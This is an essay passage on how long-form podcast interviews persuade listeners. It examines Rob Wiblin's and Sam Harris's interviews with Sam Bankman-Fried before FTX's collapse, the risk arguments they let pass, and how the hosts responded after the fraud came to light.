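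Most persuasion experiments have tested formats other than long interviews. In 2024 Chmel and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for several months, and paid some of them to answer quizzes about the videos. The paid participants moved towards more liberal positions. Creators who seldom discussed politics had more influence per political video than those who discussed it constantly, and viewers found them more trustworthy. This fits the pledges that followed Harris's rare endorsement of giving, although a few months of short videos differ in many ways from one long interview.

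Trust becomes a problem when a guest is wrong and the host doesn't object. In 2024 the BBC examined 15 health episodes of The Diary of a CEO and counted an average of 14 harmful claims per episode, each contradicting extensive scientific evidence. Bartlett, the host, let many pass with little challenge. The BBC didn't test what viewers believed afterwards.

Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments on how replies to science denial affect an audience. Participants followed a discussion in which someone denied the science on a subject such as vaccination. An opponent then corrected the facts, pointed out the speaker's misleading techniques, did both, or didn't respond. The denial did the most damage to people's attitudes and intentions when it went unanswered. Either kind of reply reduced the damage, and doing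 both worked no better than doing one. A host who can't match a guest's expertise on every point can therefore still help by pointing out misleading techniques.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear a long interview on existential risk and then measured what they understood or believed. The Shulman episode would suit such an experiment well. Researchers could give one group the full recording, another a 20-minute cut and a third only the calculation, then ask each group a month later what the 1% meant and how likely they thought extinction was.

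In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 forecasters with excellent records and 80 specialists spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones. At the end, the typical forecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the typical specialist put it at about 6%. The participants hardly moved towards each other, although they had far more time than a podcast listener and could reply to arguments. 80,000 Hours later interviewed Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, about whether such projects can produce agreement.

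### Two interviews with Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and, by early 2022, was the largest new donor to existential-risk work. Harris interviewed him for Making Sense in December 2021. They discussed how he had become so rich before 30, the Giving What We Can pledge, lobbying for pandemic preparedness and how to avoid stigmatising wealth. Harris also raised the risks of cryptocurrency, but the conversation was mainly about what a generous billionaire should do with his money, on the assumption that the money was really his.

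80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022) came out in April and lasted 200 minutes. Wiblin introduced his guest as a vegan who slept on a beanbag at the office, still had roommates and had taken the 10% pledge in 2016. He also told listeners where they could apply for grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation.

Within the first quarter of an hour, Wiblin told Bankman-Fried that some people doubted he would really give the money away, and invited him to say something that would convince them. Bankman-Fried answered that he had given between $50 million and $100 million so far, that critics could fairly call this public relations, and that they should check again in a year. Wiblin then offered his own reason to believe him. He had known Bankman-Fried for years and couldn't see what would tempt him, since Bankman-Fried had no interest in yachts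 or fast cars. Bankman-Fried admitted that he liked nice apartments, and at the time he was sharing a penthouse in the Bahamas that went on sale for almost $40 million after FTX collapsed.

The most consequential part of the conversation was about risk. Bankman-Fried argued that a person's second million dollars adds little to their happiness, while a donor can keep doing good with billions, so donors should aim for the largest possible success. Wiblin, the host, gave the example of staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, which he said would be "madness" for a private individual but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed. Because Wiblin had stated Bankman-Fried's argument for him, neither of them was in a good position to test it.

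Wiblin asked Bankman-Fried to describe the calculation behind FTX. Bankman-Fried said he had given the exchange about a 20% chance of any success, and that he was the most optimistic person at the company. The biggest exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, so he put the expected value at up to $400 million a year, or perhaps $100 million after allowing for the chance that FTX would succeed without becoming the largest. His calculation did not include what customers might lose if FTX failed.

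The blog post that accompanied the episode made the point more strongly. It compared a guaranteed donation of $1 billion with a 10% chance of donating $15 billion and recommended the gamble, because its expected value is $1.5 billion. The gamble is better only if large donations do nearly as much good per dollar as small ones, with each doubling of the money doing at least 80% more good. If each doubling did only 40% more good, the gamble would be worth less than half as much as the guaranteed donation.

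The gamble also looks good because the only thing that can be lost is the donation. It fails nine times in ten, and if each failure cost other people more than about $560 million, the certain donation would be better even if every dollar did equal good. When FTX failed, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. A host or listener could have noticed in April 2022 that the gamble left out harm to other people, without knowing anything about FTX's accounts.

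The economist Tyler Cowen had looked for a similar flaw a month earlier, when he challenged Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Cowen asked whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and then keep playing. Bankman-Fried was willing to continue, with some qualifications. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Cowen's question took less than a minute, and the answer showed more about Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk than his answer to Wiblin's friendlier version.

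Bankman-Fried gave many other interviews that spring, and their length made little difference to how much they revealed about FTX. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sam Bankman-Fried* ran for 45 minutes, and *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants to Save the World* (2022) ran for 20. In the shorter interview, he explained that a 1% chance of a billion dollars is still worth $10 million, which was also the core of what he told Wiblin.

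Bankman-Fried gave his most damaging answer that spring to a specialist, the financial writer Matt Levine. On Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots in April, Levine asked him to explain how some crypto schemes pay investors. Bankman-Fried described a box that does nothing useful but becomes valuable because people keep putting money into it. Levine said this sounded like a Ponzi scheme, and Bankman-Fried conceded that the comparison had some validity. His answer was a warning about how he saw the industry, but it didn't reveal what FTX was doing with its customers' deposits.

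### What the hosts did after the collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, nine months after Wiblin recorded the interview. FTX had secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of customers' money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

80,000 Hours left the episode online, but by November 17 it had added a warning above the transcript. It acknowledged that the podcast had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example and wrote, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Wiblin recorded a separate reaction to the collapse, then a new introduction to the interview on December 1. 80,000 Hours (2022) also linked to the original blog post and to clarifications in which Wiblin acknowledged weaknesses in the episode's discussion of risk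 and diminishing returns.

Adding a note was better than deleting the interview, because readers can still see what Wiblin asked. But anyone who heard it in April and never returned to the episode page wouldn't have seen the note. The charity came back to the subject in October 2024, when Nate Silver discussed Bankman-Fried on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

Other hosts also reconsidered their interviews. The host of the 20-minute interview replayed parts of it in *Sam Bankman-Fried Revisited*. He thought the passage about long shots partly held up, but heard it in "a really different light" now that he knew how the bets turned out.

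Harris commented on the collapse of FTX in November 2022 and discussed it at length with MacAskill in April 2024. They talked about the logic of earning money to give away, Bankman-Fried's mind and philanthropy, the character of the effective altruism community and whether a focus on the distant future causes problems. MacAskill said that people who commit fraud rarely weigh the benefits against the chance of punishment, and more often fail to see that what they are doing is fraud. If he is right, the collapse had less to do with utilitarian calculation than many critics supposed, and more to do with the fact that nobody at the company could stop its founder.

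One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was a false choice, because failing to notice that one's own conduct is wrong is itself a sign of bad character. MacAskill was also poorly placed to give an independent account. He had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money for charity when Bankman-Fried was a student, and had advised the FTX foundation's Future Fund until its whole team resigned. He knew the people involved and had suffered from the collapse, but he had an obvious interest in how Harris's listeners judged the movement.

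### Whether an interviewer should have known

The usual defence of Harris and Wiblin is that an interviewer can't be expected to audit a guest. Neither could inspect FTX's bank accounts, and people with much better access also missed the fraud. Accounting firms had audited FTX's financial statements, and the venture capital firm Sequoia lost more than $210 million on its investment. The collapse began after the news site CoinDesk obtained a document about Alameda's balance sheet. A longer interview would probably not have exposed the fraud, because Bankman-Fried was willing to lie.

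The defence succeeds as far as the missing money is concerned. Shulman's listeners could look up the US population and an agency's value for a life, and if they doubted his figure of one in six, they could substitute their own. Bankman-Fried's listeners had no way to check whether FTX kept its customers' money separate. A longer interview helps people examine reasoning they can follow, but it doesn't verify private facts, and it may make a dishonest guest seem more trustworthy.

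The defence is weaker on points that didn't require an audit. Wiblin could have challenged the argument about risk, as Cowen did. Bankman-Fried was also publicly known to have founded both FTX and a trading firm that traded on it, an obvious conflict of interest. Wiblin could have asked who at FTX could overrule Bankman-Fried, a fair question for any founder who wanted to give away billions. Early in the interview, Bankman-Fried said that his biggest job was probably to stop the company from becoming a "shitshow". Wiblin agreed that this was a challenge for any fast-growing organisation and moved on to regulation.

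Reporters also ask former colleagues about a guest's reputation. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that several of Alameda's early staff had quit in 2018 over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm, and that some had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about him. Nothing suggests that Wiblin or Harris had heard these warnings before their interviews. Calling former colleagues might have led to harder questions, though perhaps it would not have uncovered the fraud, which prosecutors dated mostly to later years.

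Wiblin had more reason than Harris to make those calls. He worked for 80,000 Hours, a charity that was presenting Bankman-Fried's career as an example to its readers, and he called Bankman-Fried a dependable donor partly because he knew him personally. Effective Ventures, then the umbrella organisation for 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return about $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A host who only wants to explain a guest's ideas can reasonably leave others to check the guest's accounts, but listeners can expect a host to do some checking before vouching for the guest's character and encouraging them to seek his money.
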